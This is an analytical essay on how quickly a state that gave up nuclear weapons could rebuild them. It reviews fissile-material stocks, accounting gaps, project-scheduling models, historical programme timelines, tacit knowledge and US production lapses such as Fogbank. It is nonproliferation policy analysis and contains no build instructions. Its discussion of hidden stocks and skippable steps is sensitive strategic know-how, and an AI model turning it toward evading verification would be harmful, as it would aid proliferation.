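About 146 tonnes of the total are under international safeguards. The rest is subject only to obligations not to use it for military purposes. The stock has grown by 55 tonnes since 2012, mostly from commercial reprocessing, according to *Cap and Eliminate Civil Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation.

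The amount of plutonium a country owns is a poor guide to its breakout time when the plutonium is in another country, as most of Japan's is. Japan's total holdings did not change in 2025, but its stock at home grew by about 1.3 tonnes after a shipment of MOX fuel for the Takahama power station, according to Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Japan's Plutonium Holdings Remain Unchanged at 44.4 Tonnes* (2026). The shipment put about 160 more significant quantities within Japan's reach. The IAEA estimates that converting fresh MOX fuel into weapon components would take one to three weeks.

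Civil stocks of HEU are much smaller. France declared about 5.4 tonnes, of which 3.7 tonnes had not been in a reactor, and Britain declared 637 kg. Germany, which has never had nuclear weapons, reported about 1.4 tonnes, most of it in spent fuel from research reactors.

### Does power-reactor plutonium count?

Most civil plutonium comes from power reactors, and experts have argued for decades about its military value. Fuel usually stays in a power reactor for years, so its plutonium contains a larger share of the heavier isotopes than weapon-makers prefer. This "reactor-grade" plutonium gives off more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium. It also makes a weapon harder to design and its explosion less predictable.

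Those who doubt that a state would make weapons with plutonium from power stations can point out that the nuclear-armed states made most of their plutonium in special reactors, although power stations could have supplied some of it more cheaply. The Japanese experts in the *Sankei* document reportedly ruled out using it too. If they were right, most civil plutonium, in Japan and worldwide, is irrelevant to breakout time.

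The IAEA, by contrast, applies its 8 kg figure to power-reactor plutonium. It excludes only plutonium with at least 80 per cent of the isotope plutonium-238, far more than power-reactor plutonium contains. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) likewise treats the separated plutonium in commercial plants as material that could go directly into a weapon. The US government disclosed in 1977 that a device it tested in 1962 contained reactor-grade plutonium. Sceptics reply that the plutonium came from Britain, that its exact composition is still secret, and that it was probably purer than what modern power reactors produce. This is a fair objection to the test as evidence, but the US Department of Energy concluded more generally in 1997 that both novice and advanced weapon-makers could use reactor-grade plutonium.

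Part of the disagreement is about the endpoint. The IAEA asks whether a state could make any nuclear explosive at all, while the experts in the *Sankei* document were considering a miniaturised warhead. It seems prudent to count power-reactor plutonium when estimating the time to a first device. The doubters have a better case for a reliable missile warhead, and an analyst might reasonably add time for the extra design work.

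The dispute matters less for a state that used to have nuclear weapons. Its designers have more experience, and it has better material to use unless it has disposed of its old military stocks.

### Material from old weapons and submarines

Most of the world's HEU is military. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of plutonium were in weapons or available for them at the beginning of 2025. All of this material would still exist if every nuclear-armed state dismantled its warheads, and the plutonium alone would come to about 17,500 significant quantities.

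Governments can dispose of such material, but recently they have tended to keep it. The 49.4 tonnes that the United States declares as civil are mostly surplus military plutonium, and IPFM believes most of this is still in weapon components. The IAEA's conversion time for those is effectively zero because the components already exist. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. That October Russia formally left an agreement under which it had pledged not to use 25 tonnes of weapons plutonium for military purposes.

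France reduced its arsenal in the 1990s but kept the fissile material, and it now says it will use that material to make new weapons as necessary. This shows that a state can keep material from old warheads for thirty years and still regard it as a military reserve. France's plan is not strictly reconstitution, because France never disarmed.

Some navies run submarines and aircraft carriers on HEU, and the United States uses some uranium from former weapons as naval fuel. A state could give up its nuclear weapons but keep its nuclear submarines and a store of fresh HEU to fuel them. Perkovich and Acton point out that international inspectors could not verify how much material naval fuel contained, because its details are classified. They consider naval use perhaps the biggest barrier to ending the production and use of HEU. Navies can convert to LEU, as France was already doing when they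 wrote, but the United States would probably have to give up reactors that run on one load of fuel for the life of the ship.

### Accounting error

So far, these estimates have assumed that outsiders know how much material a state has, but even the state may not know exactly. Material sticks inside pipes and equipment, gets lost in scrap and waste, and is hard to measure in many forms. The difference between what the records show and what is there is called "material unaccounted for".

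The measurement error is already large at civil plants. A reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the planned capacity of Rokkasho, takes in roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, since spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent is therefore around 80 kg. A loss must be about three times the uncertainty for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Kuperman and colleagues put this threshold at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

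The gaps in military programmes are larger. When the United States compared its records with its actual holdings in the mid-1990s, it was 2.8 tonnes short of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes short of uranium-235. Perkovich and Acton estimate that this would be enough for around a thousand warheads. Britain found about 0.3 tonnes more plutonium and 0.2 tonnes more HEU than its records showed. Hiding material would not produce a surplus, so the British result suggests that poor records and measurement errors can explain gaps of this kind without any cheating.

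International inspectors would know less than these national auditors did. The United States used up at least 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of HEU in nuclear tests, so inspectors could not check those amounts and would have to rely on American figures.

For Russia, Perkovich and Acton cite an uncertainty of about 4 per cent, enough for around 4,000 warheads. Both numbers need some caution. The percentage comes from the American operation to remove HEU from Kazakhstan in the 1990s, which involved only a small part of the Soviet stock. The warhead count assumes much less material in each weapon than a significant quantity. At the full 25 kg each, 4,000 weapons would need 100 tonnes of uranium-235. That would be 4 per cent of a 2,500-tonne stock, which is about twice all the HEU in the world today. A more conservative count would still be alarming. IPFM estimates that Russia has about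 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, and 4 per cent of that is 440 significant quantities.

Better measurement could narrow these margins, but it could not close them. To check American or Russian HEU to within one significant quantity, inspectors would need an error of less than 0.01 per cent, whereas Perkovich and Acton expect at least a few per cent even from honest accounts. A former senior Chinese nuclear official told one of them that the uncertainties in the American and Russian inventories were larger than everything China had ever produced. (An agreement on AI training would face a similar problem with unaccounted chips.)

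### What a hidden stock does to an estimate

An accounting gap means inspectors can't rule out hidden material, though it isn't evidence that a state has hidden any. Breakout time is the time a state would need by its fastest route, so an estimate that counts only declared material can easily be too long.

Suppose a disarmed state has declared its spent fuel and has no reprocessing plant. Analysts think it would need 7 months to build one and separate enough plutonium, then 5 months to finish a device, for a total of 12 months. If other governments need 9 months for their response to work, as in the earlier example, they have 3 months to spare. Now suppose the state secretly kept 8 kg of plutonium metal. It could then skip the first 7 months and finish a device in 5 months, which is 4 months before the response could work. If it had also hidden finished components, it might need only weeks.

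The governments' 9 months would probably grow too. Monthly inspections can reveal that declared material is missing, but they would not show that the state had used hidden material it never declared. The state also would not need to build a reprocessing plant, which satellites or informants might otherwise reveal.

Averaging hides the danger of a secret stock. If analysts put the chance of one at one in ten, the expected breakout time falls only from 12 months to 11.3, which is still well above the 9 months needed for a response, but the response fails in the one case in ten where the stock exists. An estimate would be more useful if it gave the breakout times with and without a hidden stock, together with the probability that one exists, even if that probability is largely guesswork.

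South Africa produced only a small amount of HEU and gave inspectors full access to its records and staff, but they could conclude only that its figures were reasonable given the normal uncertainties. A larger programme would leave more room for doubt. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Perkovich and Acton quote, is somewhat more hopeful about detecting hidden warheads. A state would have to guard and maintain them, keep records and tell at least a few people what they were for, and any of this might give them away. Fissile material on its own needs less attention than a warhead, and Perkovich and Acton think that a state able to make it would have no difficulty keeping a secret stock.

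## Estimates from models of the whole project

A state needs more than fissile material to build a nuclear weapon, and it can do much of the other work while it is still obtaining the material. To estimate when the weapon would be finished, an analyst has to schedule all the jobs together, as engineers have done for large industrial projects since the late 1950s. For nuclear weapons, this method usually gives an estimate of years, even when the state starts with all the fissile material it needs.

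### The longest chain

The planner lists every job, estimates how long each will take and notes which ones have to wait for others. In the simplest version, a job can start only after all the jobs it depends on have ended, so:

finish of a job = latest finish among the jobs it depends on + its own duration

Planners calculate the project's finish date by working forward from the first job to the last. The longest chain of dependent jobs, called the critical path, sets that date. A job off the critical path has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without delaying the project.

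In an invented example, a disarmed state needs 10 weeks to obtain fissile material. It needs 30 weeks for all the weaponisation work that it can do without the material, and then 4 weeks for final assembly, which has to wait for both. The total is 34 weeks:

total = longer of (10, 30) + 4 = 34

If the state gets its material in 5 weeks, the whole project still takes 34 weeks. Other governments could delay the project by making the material harder to get only if they added more than 20 weeks to that job, because it has 20 weeks of slack.

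If the people who built the old weapons are still available and can do the weaponisation work in 6 weeks, the total falls to 14 weeks and obtaining the material is on the critical path. Halving the time for material, which made no difference before, would now cut the total to 10 weeks. How much time a stock of HEU saves a disarmed state therefore depends on how quickly the state can do everything else.

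### A model with three groups of countries

The figures in *Swords from Plowshares*, which Wohlstetter's team published in 1977, come from a very simple model of this kind. The nine countries with fissile material would need one year for weaponisation. The fifteen countries that had only a reactor, among them Argentina, South Korea, Pakistan and Iran, would need four years to build a reprocessing plant. They could work on weaponisation at the same time, so it did not add a fifth year. Every other country would also have to build a reactor, which brought the total to six years or more.

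Sagan found a flaw in the four-year figure. The team never explained how a state could make plutonium metal before the plant that separates the plutonium was running. At least one of the four weaponisation jobs has to wait until the plant is running, so the total should be somewhat more than four years. The correction is probably small, since the IAEA allows only weeks for conversion when everything else is ready.

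A mistake about the plant would matter far more, because the three-year difference between the two groups depends entirely on the estimate of how long the plant would take to build. If the Oak Ridge memorandum was right about how quickly a state could build a simple plant, this job would no longer be on the critical path, and the fifteen countries would need little more than the year that the team gave the other nine.

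Sagan objects that, by working from American experience, the team assumed that other countries would follow the same technical route with similar competence and urgency, and that neither domestic politics nor foreign pressure would delay the work. He considers the estimate of six years for a country starting from nothing especially low, because the team seems to have assumed that other countries would be willing to sell the plants. He also credits the study with helping to bring about the export rules that made its forecast less likely to come true.

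### Two hundred tasks

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, built a much more detailed model, with about 200 tasks (196, by Sagan's count) and about 600 links between them. The hypothetical state has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, produces its own uranium concentrate and works in secret. It chooses a simple uranium weapon that it can trust without a full-scale test. The project ends when the state has produced a first batch of six weapons.

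The state can hurry any task by spending more on it. Each task has a normal duration and a shortest possible one, and the use of each resource rises in proportion to the time saved:

use = normal use × (1 + (a − 1) × weeks saved / most weeks that the state could save)

Here a is a multiplier that depends on the resource. It is 1.2 for scientists and engineers, so doing a task as fast as possible takes 20 per cent more of their labour than doing it at the normal pace. It is 2 for energy and unskilled labour. Once a task reaches its shortest duration, more money has no effect. This assumption looks generous to the state, since extra staff often slow real projects down at first. The computer then searches for the schedule that finishes earliest within the budget.

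| Starting position | Weeks to the first batch | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate, budget of $190 million | 338 | 6.5 |
| The same, with money and all other resources doubled | 260 | 5.0 |
| Centrifuge process at the prototype stage, with uranium gas to feed it | 216 | 4.2 |
| 300 kg of HEU metal already in hand | 208 | 4.0 |

Sagan describes the first two results as a normal programme and a crash programme, but each is the earliest date the state could reach given what it can spend. Even the 338-week schedule includes some rushed tasks. Doubling all resources saves only 23 per cent of the time because many tasks are already close to their shortest duration or have to wait for others.

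The last two rows are the most relevant to a disarmed state. A state that acquired enough HEU for all six weapons would still need four years, although Harney and colleagues note that some experts regard having that much HEU as nearly equivalent to having a deliverable weapon. It would finish only eight weeks before a state that had a prototype centrifuge process and still had to enrich its uranium. Enrichment adds so little time from that stage because most of it can happen alongside the other work, which takes about four years anyway.

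Analysts of Iran argued for years about how many days or weeks it needed to make the material for a weapon. In this model, saving all of that time would barely change the date of a state's first weapon, contrary to what the enrichment arithmetic might suggest. This result is only as reliable as the four-year estimate for everything else, which is open to doubt.

### What a former weapon state could leave out

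Sagan points to three tasks in the model that a state in a hurry might shorten or drop: 24 weeks of testing one part of the weapon, 24 weeks of building a mock-up to check that it fits its delivery vehicle, and 40 weeks of finalising the design. He thinks these reflect the high reliability and strict safety that American weapon designers wanted during the Cold War, and that it is wishful thinking for anyone trying to prevent a bomb to assume that a government in a hurry would hold to the same standards. He also sees a bias towards underestimating the time, because the model assumes that the state runs its project competently, and many would not. He does not claim to know which bias is larger.

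A former weapon state could more plausibly skip these tasks, because it has done them before. It had a finished design that it trusted and perhaps a missile or aircraft that carried the weapon. If all three tasks follow one another on the critical path, skipping them saves 88 weeks, and the state that already has HEU needs 120 weeks instead of 208. It saves less if some of the tasks run in parallel or if another chain of tasks becomes the longest.

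That still leaves more than two years, so a disarmed state could break out in months only if it avoided much of the remaining work too. Some of this work is building and equipping workshops. A state that kept suitable workshops for other purposes could skip part of it, while a state that had demolished them would have to rebuild, though with a good idea of what to build. A state with a commercial enrichment plant that it is willing to use openly can skip the tasks at the start of the project, from preparing the uranium to setting up an enrichment process. If it wants secrecy, it has to build another plant, though its experience means it doesn't have to develop the process again.

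Sagan's last objection, that the model assumes the state has done none of the weaponisation work secretly in advance, applies especially to disarmed states. A disarmed state did all of that work years ago, so the time it needs to rebuild depends on how much of the result it still has.

Harney and colleagues found that even for the state that already had HEU, one item of manufacturing equipment had 24 weeks of slack. An embargo that held up the item by 20 weeks would not delay the first weapon, while one that held it up by 40 weeks would delay the weapon by 16 weeks. The state needs this item whichever enrichment method it uses, so it could not avoid the embargo by switching methods.

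### Averages from real programmes

A different approach is to look up how long real programmes took, ignoring the individual tasks. *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis* (Zentner, Coles and Talbert, 2005) did this for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Its averages cover the work up to the production of material and leave out weaponisation. In the table, "successful" means that a country made more than a few grams of material, and "production" means that it made significant quantities.

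| Technology | Countries interested | Successful | Average years to pilot plant | Average years to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Aerodynamic enrichment | 3 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chemical enrichment | 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

The average times to production are much longer than the modelled times, except for electromagnetic enrichment. In Harney's 338-week schedule, a state using aerodynamic enrichment, which separates the isotopes in fast-moving gas, finishes six weapons in six and a half years. According to the laboratory's figures, the only country that succeeded with that technology apparently needed 18 years just to produce the material.

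Zentner and colleagues argued that their figures were representative of current efforts and could serve as a starting point for models. Sagan disagrees, although he considers the study the most detailed in the open literature and approves of its including failed programmes. Export controls have become stricter, so a country starting late faces obstacles that earlier ones did not, while help from a foreign government or a smuggling network can shorten the time. The averages also mix rich industrial countries with poor ones. For the same reason, he argues, even the shortest time on record would be a doubtful "worst case" for a particular country.

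The averages themselves have problems. Two of them can only come from a single country. The three years for electromagnetic enrichment reflect a wartime programme with enormous resources, as Zentner and colleagues acknowledge. No country succeeded with chemical enrichment, so it is unclear what its 11-year average time to production measures. The average for centrifuges presumably covers only countries that reached production, so it leaves out the eleven that never succeeded and makes the technology look quicker to develop than it was for most countries that sought it.

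India's record is more informative about a disarmed state than any of the averages. India built its first reprocessing plant, at Trombay, in six years with American help. The second, at Tarapur, took nearly seventeen years to work properly. The third, at Kalpakkam, took less than three, which Zentner and colleagues attribute to the experience gained at Tarapur. The average of between eight and nine years is a poor estimate for any of the three. Kalpakkam suggests that a country which has built a plant before can be several times faster, but this isn't reliable, because India already had experience from Trombay when it built Tarapur.

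Estimates for reprocessing also depend heavily on the method. Oak Ridge, working from a paper design for a crude plant, thought four to six months possible. Wohlstetter's engineers allowed four years. Zentner and colleagues thought even ten years would be "very optimistic" for a country trying for the first time in 2005 without help. The plants were not all the same, and few of the historical programmes were racing to finish, but differences in size and urgency seem unlikely to explain a factor of twenty or more. Designers working on paper tend to leave out mistakes, whereas historical averages include delays from every cause.

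### Distributions instead of dates

Both the 338 weeks and the laboratory's 14 years are single numbers, even though nobody can know in advance how long a difficult job will take. When jobs run in parallel, using the average time for each can underestimate how long the project will take on average. Suppose the state needs to complete two parallel jobs, each equally likely to take 20 or 40 weeks, independently of the other. Each takes 30 weeks on average, so a planner who puts the averages into the formula gets 30 weeks. But the project has to wait for the slower job, and in three cases out of four at least one job takes 40 weeks. The project therefore takes 35 weeks on average, and this average moves closer to 40 as more such jobs are added.

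The quarter of cases in which both jobs go well is more worrying for governments hoping to respond in time. If they need 25 weeks, the state finishes too early in one case out of four, after 20 weeks, even though the average of 35 weeks is 10 more than they need. The test that compares breakout time with response time should therefore include the chance of an early finish as well as the average.

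Researchers at Texas A&M University built a tool that produces such a distribution. Sweeney's dissertation there, *Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2014), represents a weapons programme as a Petri net, a diagram of stages connected by activities. Markers move through the diagram to record progress, and an activity can begin once all the stages it depends on have markers. Each activity takes a random time within a range the analyst has chosen. Running the simulation many times gives a spread of dates for the first weapon the state could deliver by conventional means.

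The tool makes three assumptions that Charlton, in *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*, calls simple: the state has decided to build a weapon, the analyst knows the possible routes to one, and the analyst can estimate the time for each activity. The first is part of any breakout estimate, but the other two assume answers to much of what Sagan and Harney's group disagree about. A simulation can show how uncertainty about each activity adds to uncertainty about the whole project, but it can't supply a good estimate for an activity that nobody outside the programme understands.

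Sweeney tested the tool on the Manhattan Project and on the programmes of Pakistan and South Africa. He found that A. Q. Khan, the engineer who brought centrifuge technology from Europe to Pakistan, changed the country's route to a weapon but may have made little difference to how long it took. This could be because the other route, or the rest of the work, would have taken about as long anyway. *Nuclear Weapons Latency Calculation to Verify the Historical India Case* (Nurym, 2021), by a student at the same university, applied the tool to India's 1974 test. The university's nuclear security centre, NSSPI (2021), described the resulting time estimates as reasonably accurate.

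Such tests are weaker than they sound. An analyst looking back knows which route the country took and roughly how long the main activities lasted, so a good match shows mainly that the diagram is sensible. Sweeney acknowledged that nobody can test a simulation of future events by experiment. (How well forecasts did when nobody yet knew the outcome is a separate matter, and past cases give some evidence on it.)

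The tool is probably more reliable for comparing policies than for predicting a date. Sweeney found that South Korea would need less time to build a weapon if it developed either of two kinds of reprocessing, and especially if it developed commercial enrichment. Johansen (2016), in *The Nuclear Weapons Latency Value of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, used durations from Pakistan's programme where Iranian ones were missing, and found that the 2015 deal considerably lengthened the time Iran would need. Any errors in the borrowed durations would affect the estimates both with and without the deal, so the difference between the two may still hold even if both dates are wrong.

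Other groups have tried to include more of the politics. *Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons* combines uncertain times between the stages of a programme with the choices of the people who direct it, using Pakistan as its case. This partly answers Sagan's complaint that technical models ignore leaders and their rivalries, but it requires more assumptions. Sweeney also needed considerably more assumptions when he let the simulated state choose its own route, though he thought this might make the estimate more accurate in some cases. Duchene (2012), in *Modeling the technical means to produce nuclear weapons*, relied instead on a country's industry, education and experience with nuclear fuel. The first two are the kind of broad measure that led an earlier data set to rate South Africa as less than fully capable.

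None of these models was made for disarmed states, but NSSPI's *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a page describing the Texas project, proposes using the project's tool to study them. It says that any state that once had a strong nuclear deterrent could clearly break out quickly, and that the tool could show which parts of the state's former programme matter most. The simulation would then need durations for a second attempt, but its test cases are all first attempts.

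### Starting from the same metal

Material calculations give hours, days or weeks, while models of the whole project give years. They differ partly because they measure the time to different endpoints, since enriching uranium is only one step in building a weapon. But the gap remains even if every estimate starts with fissile material already available.

| Estimate | What the state already has | Finish line | Time |
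|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA conversion time | HEU or plutonium metal, working workshops and all the non-nuclear parts | Metal components for a weapon | 7–10 days |
| Wohlstetter's team | Access to fissile material and advanced nuclear industry | First bomb, including a test | Up to 1 year |
| Harney and colleagues | HEU metal, but no weaponisation work done | Six weapons | 208 weeks |

The longest time is at least 140 times the shortest, mostly because the estimates assume different amounts of finished work, as the second column shows. The IAEA's experts assumed that the state had finished every job except the last few, because they wanted to know how often inspectors should visit. Harney's team was studying a first-time builder, so it assumed that no jobs were finished. Neither group was describing a country that had once done all the work and then dismantled the results.

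The pace of the work explains some of the remaining difference. The state in Harney's model has to work in secret on a budget of $190 million. The Japanese experts in the *Sankei* document expected a prototype warhead to cost roughly ten times as much, at the exchange rate of the time. A rich industrial country that broke out openly could spend more, but doubling the budget in the model cut the time by only a quarter, so money alone would not reduce four years to a few months. Dropping tests and reliability checks might save more time. Most of the historical averages are longer still, probably because they include years in which governments hesitated, lost interest or could not buy what they needed.

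To estimate how long a disarmed state would take, an analyst would therefore have to decide which jobs the state could skip, which it could repeat quickly and which it would have to redo in full. Inspectors can help assess the buildings and machines, but they would find it much harder to judge how fast the old staff, or the people they trained, would be after twenty years away from the work. In the invented example, the staff's speed alone changes the total from 34 weeks to 14.

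## Evidence on whether weapon-making skill survives

A state that stops making nuclear weapons loses different parts of its capability at different rates. Its drawings, test results and manuals can last as long as someone maintains the archive. Hands-on skill depends on people, who change jobs, retire and die. A production line needs machines, trained staff and outside suppliers all at once, and it can become unworkable within months of closing. To estimate how much of a former weapon state's advantage remains after five, ten or thirty years, an analyst has to assess the documents, people and factories separately.

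### A bomb design from the library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb without using secret information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because analysts at the time worried about how many more countries, an unknown number N, might get the bomb.

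The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published what the government has released about the project. The physicists' task was to design a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion. They could use anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they could have no contact with classified information. All communication with their supervising committee had to be in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

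The laboratory expected this to take a year. It took about three, although the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total. They could have finished much sooner with a simpler design, but they chose a harder one, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test". The physicists thought their design was credible without a real test, and a State Department official called it workable. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the laboratory's report, told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. The government still withholds the detailed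 assessment, so outsiders have to take this verdict largely on trust.

The experiment suggests that losing the drawings would not matter very much to a disarmed state. A small team of good physicists could replace them with a year or so of full-time work while other people rebuilt the plants. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would do, since the three in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

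The experiment cannot show how long it takes to make a weapon, because nobody made one. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants and workshops. They estimated that producing the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. *Weekly document 8* (2012), a blog post about the experiment, argues that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and putting them together without getting killed.

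### Copies that took longer than the original

Frank told officials that many people after the war had thought the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. He believed that most technical people would find real understanding much harder to pass on. Sociologists call what the papers leave out tacit knowledge, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents cannot store or transfer it.

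The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapon design stopped and the last designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A state could still make them again, but it would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

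Part of their evidence is that the first bomb-makers badly misjudged how hard the job would be. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article from the same year, recounts that Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

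Their strongest evidence comes from the history of later programmes. The table gives each programme's time from the start of development to the first successful test, using dates from the version of their article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | None | 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy | 4 |
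| Britain, 1947–52 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 |
| Livermore, 1952–55 | Los Alamos's written knowledge and American fissile material | 3 |
| France, 1955–60 | No known contact with earlier weapon designers | 5 |
| China, about 1955–64 | A few useful papers left by Soviet advisers | 9 |

Britain's case is the closest to that of a disarmed state. Britain had people who had recently helped to make the bomb, and they wrote a working manual from memory so that their country could copy it without repeating the work done at Los Alamos. They could list the components clearly, but they had not worked on every part of the project, and they could not make a part just from knowing what it should look like. An early plan was for fewer than 400 staff across the whole atomic research establishment. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 on weapons, and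 the team never produced an exact copy.

Some of those five years had nothing to do with skill, because other parts of the British government were reluctant to release trained staff and Britain had less money for producing fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nearly every programme had to produce its material and design its weapon at the same time, so nobody knows how long design alone would have taken. They conclude that the record cannot support any statement of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

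The Livermore case avoids this difficulty because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material. It also had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Even so, its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, its third was a disappointment, and it had no success until March 1955. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper in the CIA's journal, points out that the new laboratory was deliberately trying designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, so these results are not a clean measure of what documents cannot teach. A disarmed state in a hurry would presumably go back to a design that had worked.

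### Replies to the uninvention argument

As far as anyone knows, the first test of every overseas programme succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against their argument. If unwritten skill were as local and fragile as the strongest version of the theory implies, some of those first tests should have failed, as Livermore's did. The successes suggest that patient work by a large staff can replace the missing experience, though it takes longer.

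MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of current and retired weapon designers, who insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgement. Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to say so. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' own computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a fair answer, but nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons, so what they said about judgement may not apply to simple ones.

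A newer objection is that states can now buy much of what the first programmes had to invent, and that software and precision machines do jobs that once needed skilled people. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of this. Iraq's programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had plenty of money and bought a great deal of advanced equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it still had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design, which MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute largely to a shortage of skilled people. Iraq is not a very clean test either, because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and forced it to use a harder method of obtaining fissile material.

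MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves note that people who design reactors and handle nuclear fuel use some of the same skills as weapon-makers, and that some military and civilian work with explosives overlaps with the rest. For a disarmed state with a civilian nuclear industry, this is the most important reply to their argument. In South Africa, foreign cooperation on nuclear power made the country's nuclear engineers more competent in general, although it did not directly help the weapons programme. A country that runs a large nuclear industry therefore keeps some of its weapon-making skill in use, even if it doesn't intend to.

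They also accept that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that knowledge of the bomb's feasibility will not disappear. Dennis concludes from the same history that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but causes more early failures, higher costs and delay. That seems right, and only the delay matters for an estimate of breakout time.

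### Thirty-five years without a production line

The United States still has thousands of nuclear weapons, but it stopped making new ones at the end of the Cold War and has been trying to recover parts of the process ever since. In 1989 the government closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made the plutonium cores of its warheads, for breaking environmental rules. The closure interrupted production of cores for the W88, a submarine missile warhead, and Los Alamos had to learn to make them.

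Christopher Ford, a former State Department official then at the Hudson Institute, based this account in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) on interviews with experts at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the laboratory that makes many of the non-nuclear parts. Los Alamos delivered its first new core in 2003, fourteen years after the closure, and no core passed the government's quality review until 2007. Many of the original experts were still around, but the new workshop had to meet modern safety rules, and for lack of space it used a different manufacturing method, which slightly changed the core's performance. The W88 leaves little room for error, and the laboratory could no longer use a test explosion to check whether the change mattered.

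Those fourteen years are a poor measure of how long the work takes, because the government saw no particular need for new cores during the first few. After testing stopped in 1992, it realised that it would have to keep dismantling warheads to check them and replace the cores this used up.

Making a few cores is also much easier than running a factory. At the height of the Cold War the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 a year. Scheber (2025) wrote in *Responsive Infrastructure* that the country had not produced them in series since 1989 and still had no operational production capability. In 2015 the plan was for Los Alamos to be able to make 50 to 80 a year by 2023. Congress later required at least 80 a year by 2030, and the expected date has since slipped to about 2035, 46 years after Rocky Flats closed. Scheber's publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, advocates a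 larger weapons complex and so has a reason to stress the delays, but the missed targets are official.

How relevant this evidence is to breakout time depends on whether a state wants a large arsenal or a single device. The American record suggests that the factory needed for a large arsenal could take longer than anything else. For a single device, a state needs only a workshop that can make a few parts. Los Alamos had one within two decades, under peacetime rules and with little urgency for part of that time.

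### The material nobody could make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, another submarine missile warhead. In 2000 the government began planning to refurbish these warheads, with work due to start in 2007, and discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more. Government auditors, whom Ford cites, found that the agency in charge had kept few records of how it had made Fogbank in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

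The laboratories and plants built a new process almost from scratch, and at first the product was not good enough. By 2007 the delay had become a crisis. They succeeded in 2008, but the scientists did not know which of their changes had solved the problem. They later found that the material needed an impurity, which the old process had introduced by accident and the cleaner modern process had left out.

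The original workers had not known about the impurity either, so this was not quite a loss of tacit knowledge. Better records or a retired expert might not have revealed it. The knowledge existed only in the sense that running the old production line gave the right result. A state that scraps a production line can lose such knowledge without noticing until it tries to start again.

A simpler example shows that moving a production line takes time even with careful planning. In the 1990s the government transferred production of neutron generators, a non-nuclear warhead component, from a plant in Florida to Sandia. The Florida plant last operated in 1992. Sandia began production in 1999 and could make at most about 1,500 a year, compared with 6,900 at the old plant. The weapons complex had stockpiled components in advance to cover the gap. A state preparing to disarm could do the same, which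 would considerably shorten the time it needed to rebuild.

### What the staff told Ford

The experts Ford interviewed worried more about losing skilled people than facilities, saying that with enough money one could rebuild almost anything physical, but that lost knowledge might be gone for good. They described weapon design as partly an art that older designers pass on to younger ones, as a craftsman teaches an apprentice, and repeatedly said that one has to do the work to learn it. One expert said of remaking the W88's core, "We could do it after ten years, but it was really hard," and wondered whether anyone could after twenty years, or fifty.

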